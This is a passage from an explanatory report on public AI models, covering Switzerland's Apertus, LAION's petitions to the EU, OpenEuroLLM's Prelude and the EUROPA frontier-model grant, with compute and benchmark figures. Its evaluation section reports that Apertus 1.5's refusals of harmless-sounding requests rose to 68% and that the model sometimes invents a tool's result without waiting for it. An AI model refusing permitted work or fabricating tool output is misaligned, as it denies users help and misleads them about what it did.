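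The most substantial response came from Alek Tarkowski, who later co-wrote the white paper *Public AI*. In Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), Tarkowski welcomed the idea that governments should build alternatives to commercial AI as well as regulate it. The petition's proposal would democratise AI through both public oversight of its development and open release. Tarkowski also thought that involving elected institutions could ensure responsible use of open models. This seems too hopeful, because such institutions could control what the facility trained and released but not what people did with the weights afterwards.

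LAION soon made a smaller version of its request to the EU, the only addressee of its petition that was writing a law on AI. According to LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), it published a letter to the European Parliament on 28 April 2023 and sent it to about nine members. The supporters now included ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. Most of the letter concerned the draft AI Act, which LAION feared would make open models too hard to develop. The third and last recommendation was that the EU set up large public supercomputing facilities for AI research. LAION no longer mentioned 100,000 accelerators or asked other countries to share the cost.

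A second letter followed in September, supported by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. According to the summary in LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), LAION asked the EU to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models, and to reward organisations that released foundation models openly, even if they kept their adapted versions private. The summary contains no request for a public supercomputer.

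## Apertus: Switzerland's fully open language model

Apertus is a family of language models that Swiss public institutions trained on a public supercomputer and released in September 2025. The Swiss team published what others need to rebuild its training data, whereas BigScience had to hold back more than half of its datasets. The models come in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Version 1.5, which also accepts images and sound, followed in July 2026.

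### Who built it and who paid

EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano lead the project. CSCS, which operates the Alps supercomputer, contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*. The ETH Board, the public body that supervises the two universities, helped fund the work, and partners led by Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, also contributed.

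The GPU-hours also had to cover research on specialised models for other fields. If renting an accelerator costs $2–3 an hour, 10 million GPU-hours are worth $20–30 million, roughly a thousandth of the €30–35 billion estimate for a CERN for AI. The $20–30 million doesn't include salaries. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on version 1.0, lists about a hundred people.

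Apertus had a great advantage over BLOOM because its builders already had employers and a computing centre. After the first version came out, the same universities could start on the next one without founding a new organisation. Citizens control what the team trains only indirectly, through the public bodies that fund and supervise the universities. Whether that counts as public accountability depends on how strictly one reads the Public AI Network's test.

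### Training on 15 trillion tokens

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained both models on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. The language coverage is somewhat narrower than this number suggests, because the team kept the languages in roughly the proportions in which they occur on the web, where many have very little text. Post-training covered 149 languages and the evaluation 94, so the team has not measured how well the models perform in most of the 1,811.

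Training began with broad web text. In later stages the team raised the quality threshold and the share of mathematics and code, and it saved the best sources for the last 1.5 trillion tokens.

By the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token, the larger model took

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 16 times as much as BLOOM, and somewhat less than the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. BLOOM had more than twice as many weights as the larger Apertus model but was trained on only two tokens per weight, compared with 214 for Apertus. Apertus's ratio is over ten times what DeepMind's researchers recommended for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of training compute. A high ratio makes sense for a model that other people will run, because extra training is a one-time expense, while extra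 weights make every answer more expensive.

The team used up to 4,096 accelerators at a time. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the second version, that pretraining version 1.0 used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours. They assume each accelerator draws 560 watts, which implies about 9 million GPU-hours for the two models together. On these figures, each accelerator averaged about 217 trillion useful operations per second, 22% of its nominal maximum. That is low but normal, because the average includes restarts and time spent exchanging results.

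The run went smoothly compared with BLOOM's early trials. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report one invalid value in the larger model, which they blame on faulty hardware and fixed by going back to a saved copy. They also tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but returned to the slower format when the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens.

Some of the project's results are useful even to people who never run the model. The team changed the standard design in several places, including the rule that updates the weights and the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. In a trial on a model with 3 billion weights, the new design reached the same training loss as the standard one with 30–40% fewer tokens. The team published this finding with the code, whereas a company might have kept it secret.

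### Applying today's opt-outs to yesterday's web pages

Website owners can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Developers who respect this file normally apply the version that was in place when the crawler visited. Many owners began to block AI crawlers only after ChatGPT appeared, when the archives already held years of their pages.

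Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the newer wishes to the older pages in four steps:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large cleaned collections of web pages, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They fetched the robots.txt file of every domain they could still reach, as it stood in January 2025.
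3. They checked each file for rules against a list of AI crawlers.
4. They deleted whatever those rules blocked from all their web data, going back to 2013.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

The method treats the lack of an opt-out as consent, so pages stayed in if a site had no robots.txt file or the team couldn't reach it. Authors also can't opt out copies of their articles on other people's sites, because only the owner of each site can block them. This default made a large difference when the team added images for version 1.5. According to Xu and colleagues, removing only the domains known to have opted out cut a large collection called MINT-1T by about 2%, while keeping only the domains whose robots.txt files were on record would have cut it by 96%.

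Leaving out the blocked pages seems to have reduced performance only slightly. In a separate 2025 study, Dongyang Fan, a contributor to Apertus, and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion weights with and without those pages. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the big publishers were missing. These results reflect the opt-outs in place in January 2025. If many more sites opt out, the loss will presumably grow, and it may be larger for models that can learn more from each page.

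The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. In nine languages, it dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

None of this helps someone who objects later. Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model's download page, explains that the team answers deletion requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it advises users to fetch the new weights every six months. The team can't make anyone replace an old copy, however. Version 1.5 also started from the weights of version 1.0, and leaving a web page out of later training doesn't reliably erase what a model has already learned from it. A full remedy would have to wait until the team trains a model from scratch.

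AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave version 1.5's training data summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The section on public datasets got full marks. The problem was that the team declared using crawlers but gave no details about them. The summary is meant to save publishers and photographers from having to download and search the training data themselves, so the missing details matter, even if the grades seem harsh for a model whose data is open to anyone.

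### The Goldfish objective

A model that has seen a passage many times may be able to recite it, which is a problem if the passage is private or copyrighted. The Goldfish objective, which other researchers proposed in 2024, prevents this by never training the model to predict certain tokens in the passage.

In ordinary pretraining, every token counts when the training software adjusts the weights. Under the Goldfish objective, some tokens don't. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, becomes

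L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xᵢ, and Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't. |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it gets no correction for failing to predict them.

The software has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model would eventually learn them all. To do this, Apertus's software puts the 50 tokens before each position through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It skips the token at that position for about one number in 50.

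To recite 500 tokens, the model would have to guess correctly at about ten gaps. If it guessed right half the time, it would get through all ten about once in a thousand attempts. After a wrong guess, the text usually diverges from the original. The drawback is that the model learns nothing directly from 2% of its tokens, or 0.3 trillion out of 15 trillion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose this setting because smaller trials showed no harm to performance.

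They tested it by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data. Some appeared once and others up to 128 times. They then gave the model the beginning of each passage and compared its continuation with the original, using a score that is 1 when the two match completely. The larger model averaged 0.178 on passages it had never seen, which is how much two pieces of English prose tend to overlap. It averaged 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times.

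This result looked almost too good, and it could have been a side effect of repetition. When the model always picked its most probable next token, it tended to repeat itself, and repetitive text bears little resemblance to any original. The team therefore ran the test again with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which made the output about as varied as the originals. The scores hardly changed (0.175 and 0.180).

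Of the 10,672 planted passages, 22 were exceptions, scoring 0.7 or more, and all of them came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these works are all over the web with different line breaks. One extra line break changes the 50 preceding tokens, which changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what the software hid in another.

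The 22 passages are only 0.2% of the total, but the method works worst for texts that many sites copy with small changes. These probably include song lyrics and news agency reports, whose owners are among the most likely to sue. Planting exact copies of a text doesn't test for this weakness, so a better test would have planted altered copies as well.

### A charter, and a Chinese judge

Post-training raised the question of whose values the model should follow. The team wrote a charter of 11 principles, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy, and surveyed people about it. On average, 97% of those who took a side on a principle thought chatbots should follow it. This is unsurprising, because few people oppose principles like preventing harm. The survey was less useful for deciding what to do when principles conflict.

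To apply the charter to controversial subjects, Hernández-Cano and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had the model rate possible answers from 1 to 9. They then trained Apertus towards the answers with high ratings. For version 1.5, the team again used Qwen models as judges, and also used them to write some of the training material.

This was a practical choice, much like LAION's reliance on OpenAI's CLIP. Still, it is a little odd for a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign companies. Because the Qwen models' training data isn't public, nobody outside Alibaba can find out why the judge applies the public Swiss charter as it does.

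A related problem appeared in version 1.5, which sometimes names another company as its maker, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues found nothing in their post-training data that names another maker. They suspect the model learned to do this from text generated by other models, either on the web or in published examples of reasoning.

### How good it is

At launch, Apertus was strong in languages and weak in mathematics and programming. The version with 70 billion weights scored highest of the models Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared on XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in several languages. But on six tests they had set aside during development, it averaged 51.4% after post-training. OLMo 2, a fully open American model with fewer than half as many weights, averaged 58.3%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, which is the same size as Apertus, averaged 65.8%.

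Version 1.5 improved considerably. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion, including images and audio. It also quadrupled the amount of text the models can take in at once, and added reinforcement learning and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for the larger model and its rivals with this mode switched off.

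| Test (scores in %) | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B (fully open) | K2-V2 70B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
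| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 96.2 |

The row on Switzerland is the most sobering, because Llama and Qwen did better than Apertus on a test that the Apertus team wrote itself. Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, was 19 months old when Apertus 1.5 came out, and it won 17 of the 19 comparisons that Xu and colleagues report.

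The smaller model compares better. It scored 87.1% on following instructions, ahead of every other model of similar size in the comparison, including Qwen3.5 at 84.3%. It also led the fully open models on general knowledge, though it trailed Qwen by 13 points.

Apertus remains seriously weak at reasoning. With its reasoning mode on, the larger Apertus model solved 27.9% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. OLMo 3.1 solved 80.0% and the reasoning version of K2 84.6%.

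Full openness can't explain most of this, because OLMo and K2 are fully open too. The stricter data rules may explain some of it. Two other causes have more to do with how public projects work. Version 1.0 had no reinforcement learning, which most rivals already used for mathematics and code. The team also now thinks it set the larger model's learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights, too low. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that a tight schedule kept them from trying more values at full scale. The team doubled the rate in version 1.5 and got better results, but the expensive run was already over. A company that trains several large models a year can correct such a mistake much sooner.

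Version 1.5 also has faults that the headline tests don't show. The larger model's share of made-up answers to short factual questions about real things rose from 54% to 60%, although it got better at declining to answer questions about invented people or places, doing so 88% of the time, up from 62%. It also began refusing more requests that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless. Its refusal rate on a set of these rose from 3% early in post-training to 68% at the end, although Xu and colleagues note that some of the requests do deserve a refusal.

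The best results are in translation, particularly into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Bilingual volunteers rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The new 8-billion-weight model scored 77 out of 100, up from 52 for version 1.0. EuroLLM, a European model with 22 billion weights, scored 4, and a small model from the French company Mistral scored 0. The new version scored only 34 for translations into Bernese German, but that was more than twice either rival's score. The volunteers came from the authors and their acquaintances, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much. Few companies would find it worthwhile to train a model for speakers of Sursilvan, which makes this a good use of public money.

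### Zurich's city chatbot

The most useful test outside the laboratory took place in ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich from official web pages. Liip (2026), the digital agency that built it, runs one version with a commercial OpenAI model and another with Apertus and other open software. Both versions search the same pages and pass the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer.

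An automatic system rates the answers from 1 to 6. Liip calls an answer acceptable if it scores above 2 and good if it scores above 3. A separate measure, faithfulness, runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how closely the answer sticks to the passages. These are the results for questions from real users in 2026:

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
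| Answers rated | 1,466 | 287 | 3,935 | 216 |
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Good | 40.2% | 59.2% | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Apertus gained 19 points on good answers. But Liip replaced its OpenAI model at about the same time, and the gap between Apertus and the OpenAI model only shrank from 30 points to 27.

Liip also asked both systems the same 20 questions. Apertus's average score rose from 4.40 to 4.70, and the OpenAI system's rose from 4.90 to 5.15. Apertus gave more good answers than before and fewer acceptable ones, because it now tends to refuse when it can't find the information. When asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 named the previous mayor, while version 1.5 replied that the documents didn't contain the name. The newer answer scored lower, but it is surely better than giving the wrong name.

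Part of the gap comes from the system around the model. The open version uses a weaker search component, which ranked population statistics from 2010–2013 above current ones. The open version also passes half as much text to the model, because a token from Apertus costs about four times as much as one from Luna and Liip wanted to keep the cost per question similar. Apertus scored 6 when asked in German how old the city was but 2 when asked in English, probably because the search component had trouble matching English questions to German pages.

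Liip concluded that answer quality is now equivalent on most questions. That fits the 20 test questions, where the two models tied on 12, but it is too generous for the real traffic, where more than 40% of Apertus's answers fell short of good. Luna is the smallest and cheapest model in its OpenAI family, so a city that chose Apertus would pay four times as much per token for a worse model. In return it would control its data, which is worth the money for some offices. Liip itself had not used Apertus in any client project when Swissinfo published *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* a year after the launch.

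In the same article, Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Artificialy works extensively with Apertus and has no obvious reason to underrate it. The comparison with Llama 3.3 suggests that version 1.5 hasn't closed the gap, since it trails an open model that is more than a year and a half older and wasn't the best available even when it was released.

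### Who uses it

After a year, Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derived versions. The number of deployments is a better guide to use than the number of downloads, which may include automated downloads and people who tried the model once. Nobody has published how many people those deployments serve.

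The canton of Ticino has the clearest case for using Apertus. It decided to move the automatic translation of administrative documents to the model. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and can't comfortably send them to a foreign company. According to CSCS (2026), the Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own machines to prepare local political news and to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

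Bajour and Ticino could have kept their documents private with any downloadable model, including Qwen, but only a fully open model lets them know what data it was trained on. That knowledge matters more to researchers. A team at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models. Doctors and regulators may reasonably want to know what data a medical model was trained on.

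AI Singapore, the national programme behind the SEA-LION project, adapts existing open models for Southeast Asian languages and has used several, including Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore gave the same reason, telling Swissinfo that Apertus was among the few truly open models, which matters when researchers need to know exactly what went into training. He added that this openness means giving up some data, which affects performance.

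SEA-LION is also an example of a cheaper strategy for a small country, which is to let someone else pay for pretraining and pay only for the work on its own languages. The strategy depends on others continuing to publish good models, so it works best if at least one country does what Switzerland did. Singapore benefited from Alps without contributing to it. A public good ought to work this way, but this is also why governments hesitate to pay for one.

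Apertus is easier to run than BLOOM was. Swisscom offered it to business customers from the first day, CSCS now runs a service for Swiss academics, and people elsewhere can use the Public AI Inference Utility. A compressed copy of the larger model fits on a single accelerator with 96 gigabytes of memory.

The team has also gathered some of the feedback that public laboratories lack. Users of version 1.0 complained that the model repeated itself in long conversations, which no benchmark had measured, so the team built an automatic check for it. A month before version 1.5 came out, 15 organisations tested the weights. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model could request a tool, such as a search, and then invent the result without waiting for it. But these reports come from dozens of organisations, while a commercial chatbot can collect reactions from millions of people.

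### The next version and its share of the supercomputer

The official plan is to release version 2.0 in 2027. Xu and colleagues gave the larger current model only half the extra training they had intended, to free computing time for its successor. As a result, it learned less from images than it could have, and it does worse than the smaller model on several image and audio tests.

Not everyone agrees that Apertus should get so much public computing, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that how to allocate it is a matter of debate. The project received 9 million GPU-hours for version 1.5, equivalent to about a thousand accelerators running continuously for a year. The main training runs used about 2 million of them, and the rest presumably went on experiments, post-training and evaluation. BLOOM's final run also used about a fifth of its allocation, so the computing budget for a public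 model should probably be five times what the final run needs.

Apertus has affected other users of Alps in less predictable ways. For version 1.5, the team downloaded images from a huge number of websites, a few of which were on security blacklists. The download software kept retrying sites that had denied it access, and internet providers eventually blocked one of the supercomputer's shared addresses. This could have cut off unrelated research, so the team stopped downloading until it had built a filter. Other users have also disrupted Apertus, which for about two weeks could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed the whole machine.

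Whether the computing time is well used depends on what Apertus is for. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in CSCS's announcement that the team isn't trying to rival private companies' frontier models and wants to offer trustworthy AI as a basis for other organisations' work. This aim is sensible with a budget of tens of millions of dollars, and tasks such as translating a residence permit don't require a frontier model.

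But comparing Apertus with the best closed model, as the statement does, is the easier comparison. An office that wants to run a model on its own computers is choosing between Apertus and Qwen, Gemma or Llama, which are also free and mostly better. Apertus's advantages over these are documented data, respect for opt-outs and good Romansh. Those are enough for Ticino's migration office, medical researchers and anyone who worries about copyright claims, but not yet for Liip's clients.

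The statement is also hard to reconcile with the team's writing elsewhere, where Xu and colleagues present publicly built models as the alternative to depending on a few providers. People can only switch to an alternative that does what they need, and they need models to do more and more. Version 1.5 can't call tools while it reasons, and its makers say they didn't design its post-training for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Apertus doesn't have to match the most advanced models, but if it stays two years behind while ordinary office software comes to rely on agents, even organisations that prefer it will find fewer uses for it.

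The strongest argument for continuing Apertus may be the expertise people gain by building it. At the launch, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess described Apertus as a way to strengthen expertise in research and industry, according to EPFL. About a hundred people in Switzerland have helped train a large model from scratch and are free to explain how they did it. The country would keep that knowledge even if every Apertus user switched to Qwen, although it could probably have trained the same people with a smaller model and much less computing time on Alps.

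## The European Union: from a promised CERN for AI to the EUROPA model

Switzerland built Apertus with its own money on its own supercomputer. The 27 countries of the European Union already buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, so the EU should be better placed to build a CERN for AI. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to the Centre for Future Generations' op-ed *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*.

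The EU has not built a single institution on that scale. Its RAISE pilot scheme supports scientists who use AI, and it helps pay for OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that trains open models. It has also promised supercomputer time to an Italian company, Domyn, for a much larger open model called EUROPA.

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, came directly out of von der Leyen's promise. The Commission launched it in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. RAISE is a virtual institute with no laboratory or large computer of its own. It funds networks of researchers and helps them find computing time and data, largely so that people in other sciences can use AI. Some of these researchers may well publish models, but training a general-purpose model for the public isn't one of RAISE's tasks.

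The sum is also only about a third of one percent of the €30–35 billion estimate for the original idea of a CERN for AI. CFG said that estimate was equal to a third of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget.

### OpenEuroLLM and its first model

OpenEuroLLM is closer to what supporters of public models have in mind. It began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates its 20 partners, which include universities, companies and supercomputing centres. In December 2025 EuroHPC granted it more than 10 million GPU-hours on the supercomputers LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, JUPITER in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

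The partners spent much of the first year on groundwork. They trained many small models with 2 billion weights to find out how much text in each language a larger model should get. They also helped build MixtureVitae, a training dataset of permissively licensed text, and worked with the makers of EuroLLM on synthetic text for languages with too little text of their own. Because they were using four machines, they also needed copies of the data at several sites and software that would run on all four.

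The first official model, Prelude, came out in early December 2026. It has 9.1 billion weights, and the team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 of Leonardo's accelerators. By the usual approximation, that took

6 × (9.1 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations,

which is about a third more than BLOOM and less than a tenth of the larger Apertus model. If the accelerators averaged 35% of their nominal speed, the run lasted about eight weeks and used 1.4 million GPU-hours.

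Prelude is a very open model. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announces the release of the weights, saved copies from different points in training, the code, the logs and most of the data under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The data from the last phase of training is still to come. Prelude has not had its post-training yet, so it can continue a text but can't hold a conversation or refuse a request. In the consortium's own tests, it was among the strongest of the open models compared in European languages, and about level with other fully open models of its size in English.

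English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training mix, which is a little surprising for a project about linguistic diversity. More than 30 other languages share the remaining 20%, or about 2 trillion tokens. Apertus was trained on about three times as much non-English text. The choice may still be sensible, since a model can apply some of what it learns in English to languages with less text, and the team had run experiments on this question. But the label "trained for all European languages" doesn't indicate how much text in each language the model was trained on.

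A model with 32 billion weights is already in training, and OpenEuroLLM may not have enough computing for it. If it is also trained on 10 trillion tokens, the final run would take nearly 5 million GPU-hours on chips like Leonardo's. BLOOM and Apertus 1.5 both needed about five times as much computing in total as their main runs used. At that ratio, OpenEuroLLM would need 25 million GPU-hours, well over twice its grant, though it could need fewer on JUPITER, where the chips are faster. Still, the estimate is consistent with Hajič's statement in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that getting enough computing for the final models remained a significant challenge.

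### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition for something much more ambitious: a model with at least 400 billion weights that would beat the best existing systems at a variety of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium of Domyn and two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be openly available and cover all 24 official EU languages.

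The entry rules excluded most of the people who had been building public models. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a private company under EU control had to lead each bid, and applicants had to show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion weights. Neither Charles University nor the Swiss universities behind Apertus could have led a bid. The experience requirement is reasonable, because large training runs go wrong in ways that small ones don't, but the requirement for a private leader is harder to explain when the product is meant to be free.

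The 400-billion threshold says less about a model's ability than the Commission's announcements suggest. The Commission encouraged applicants to use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, network, every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many alternative blocks, the experts, and for each token a small routing component picks a few of them and leaves the rest idle. Training compute then depends on the weights in use, so

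training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 model from December 2024 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about half as many as the 70-billion-weight Apertus took. A developer can therefore meet a threshold for total weights with relatively little computation. The idle weights let the model store more knowledge, but they help less than active ones.

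### Who will own it, and on what terms

The rules require open weights and an open architecture, which would make EUROPA an open-weight model. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised more in an interview six days after the award. He said the model would be fully open source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own machines at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*).

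When they announced the award, neither the Commission nor Domyn named a licence or said who would own the model. If the licence were permissive, ownership would hardly matter for the first version, since anyone could copy it, but the owner could keep the second version closed or sell it. Ownership would also matter if the licence had conditions like those on Llama.

Sharka's data plans could make the promise of reproducibility hard to keep. Domyn wants to gather data from institutional partners, and in June Sharka expected the first agreements with governments within weeks. Such data could be an advantage, because companies elsewhere can't collect it from the web. But a ministry that lends its documents for training may not want them published, and BigScience had to withhold more than half of its datasets for similar reasons.

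Domyn, founded in 2016 as iGenius, sells AI systems to banks, governments and defence contractors that want to own their models. Its backers include the Abu Dhabi company G42, the Dutch bank Rabobank and the American bank BNY. Companies can lead this kind of work well, as two did with BigCode, but EUROPA has no body like CERN's Council through which member countries could decide what to train next. EUROPA probably qualifies as public AI under the broader definition, because public institutions supply the computing and the result is open, but it would have trouble meeting the Public AI Network's test of public accountability.

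There has been little visible progress on the model itself. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports from late October, reports a planned size of about 500 billion weights and a release date of 2027. It also reports that on 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a small model with 4 billion weights, trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. The training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, somewhat fewer than BLOOM's.

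Domyn has built large models before. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Colosseum-355B and Domyn-Large, which has about 260 billion weights. The company compared its larger system with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* that nobody else has reproduced the results. The earlier models are decent evidence that Domyn can complete a large training run, but its own comparison is weak evidence of how good the resulting model will be.

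### Many models for the same languages

EUROPA will join many other European models. EuroLLM already covers the EU's 24 official languages. Its largest version has 22 billion weights, and the EuroLLM project reports using over 4 trillion tokens of training data. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained a 30-billion-weight model for European languages with 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI. It won those hours in an earlier EU competition, held in 2024, that divided computing time among four winners. Spain has Alia, Switzerland has Apertus, and several other countries have their own models.

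This is understandable. A government can justify spending on its own language more easily than spending on a share of somebody else's project, and it wants people at its own universities who know how to train models. Researchers also apply for time on EuroHPC's machines project by project, which tends to produce many medium-sized projects. The makers of EuroLLM see the others as allies, and the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* names OpenEuroLLM and Apertus as fellow initiatives. There is some real cooperation, for instance through Fraunhofer's institute IAIS, which belongs to both OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA.

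The teams still duplicate a lot of work. Each has to clean much of the same web text, choose a mixture of languages and work out for itself which settings make a large training run unstable. Engineers are scarce, and they spend months on problems that another team has already solved.

Merging the projects would not have produced a large model. Training Prelude took 5.5 × 10²³ operations, and training EuroLLM-22B took about 5.3 × 10²³. Tilde's model could have taken perhaps 8 × 10²³ if Tilde had used its whole allocation for one run at 30% of the chips' nominal speed. The total is about 1.9 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the computing used to train the larger Apertus model. For language models, the small amount of computing Europe provided has been a bigger problem than fragmentation. CFG blamed fragmented investment for leaving initiatives like EuroHPC too small to create competitive AI, which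 is true of investment in general.

Choosing one winner fixes part of this, because it keeps the new grant from being split four ways and makes one team responsible for a finished product. But the other projects continue, and they still compete for the same machines and people. The EU also now depends on a single team. If Domyn chooses a bad learning rate, as the Apertus team thinks it did with its own model, no second consortium will have a model of that size to fall back on.

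### How much computing EUROPA will have

Domyn calls the grant one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made. EuroHPC JU (2026) lists 12 supercomputers but gives no total for their accelerators, so the 2.5% is based on an estimate. Four machines hold nearly all the accelerators now in service. The table uses their operators' approximate accelerator counts and the chip makers' peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training.

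| Machine | Accelerators | Speed of each (trillion operations per second) | Total (10¹⁸ operations per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 989 | 23.7 |
| LUMI | 11,900 | 383 | 4.6 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,500 | 989 | 4.4 |
| Leonardo | 13,800 | 312 | 4.3 |
| All four | 54,200 | | 37.0 |

Accelerators never reach their top speed in a real run. Apertus averaged 22%, and 35% is a fair assumption for a team that does somewhat better. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the grant provides

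0.025 × (3.7 × 10¹⁹) × 0.35 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

This equals about 940 of JUPITER's accelerators for a year, or the whole of JUPITER for two weeks, and comes to 8.2 million GPU-hours. The EU, with 450 million people, is therefore giving its flagship model slightly less public computing than the Swiss team received for Apertus 1.5, an update to an existing model, which was given 9 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip.

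The estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. At Apertus's 22%, the total falls to about 6 × 10²⁴. New machines such as Alice Recoque in France could roughly double EuroHPC's capacity, and 2.5% would then come to about 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission promised "up to" 2.5%, so the actual share could be smaller.

Domyn's own hardware could matter far more. The company raised about $1.1 billion in August, roughly 90% of it as debt, to expand a supercomputer in southern Italy called Colosseum. Stanciuc describes 80 Nvidia systems with close to 6,000 Blackwell chips, rated at 115 exaflops, or 1.15 × 10²⁰ operations per second. This rating isn't comparable with the combined figure for the four public machines, which is about a third as high, because it matches Nvidia's top figure for 4-bit arithmetic, which assumes the chip can skip some of the calculations. For ordinary 16-bit training,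 the same chips would reach about 14 exaflops.

Even so, Colosseum could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at 35% of that speed, about 16 times as many as the EuroHPC grant allows. Domyn (2026), the company's announcement of the award, mentions only the EuroHPC share as computing for the project. Domyn borrowed most of the money for Colosseum and presumably needs paying customers on it, so it may not want to use months of the machine's time on a model that it gives away.

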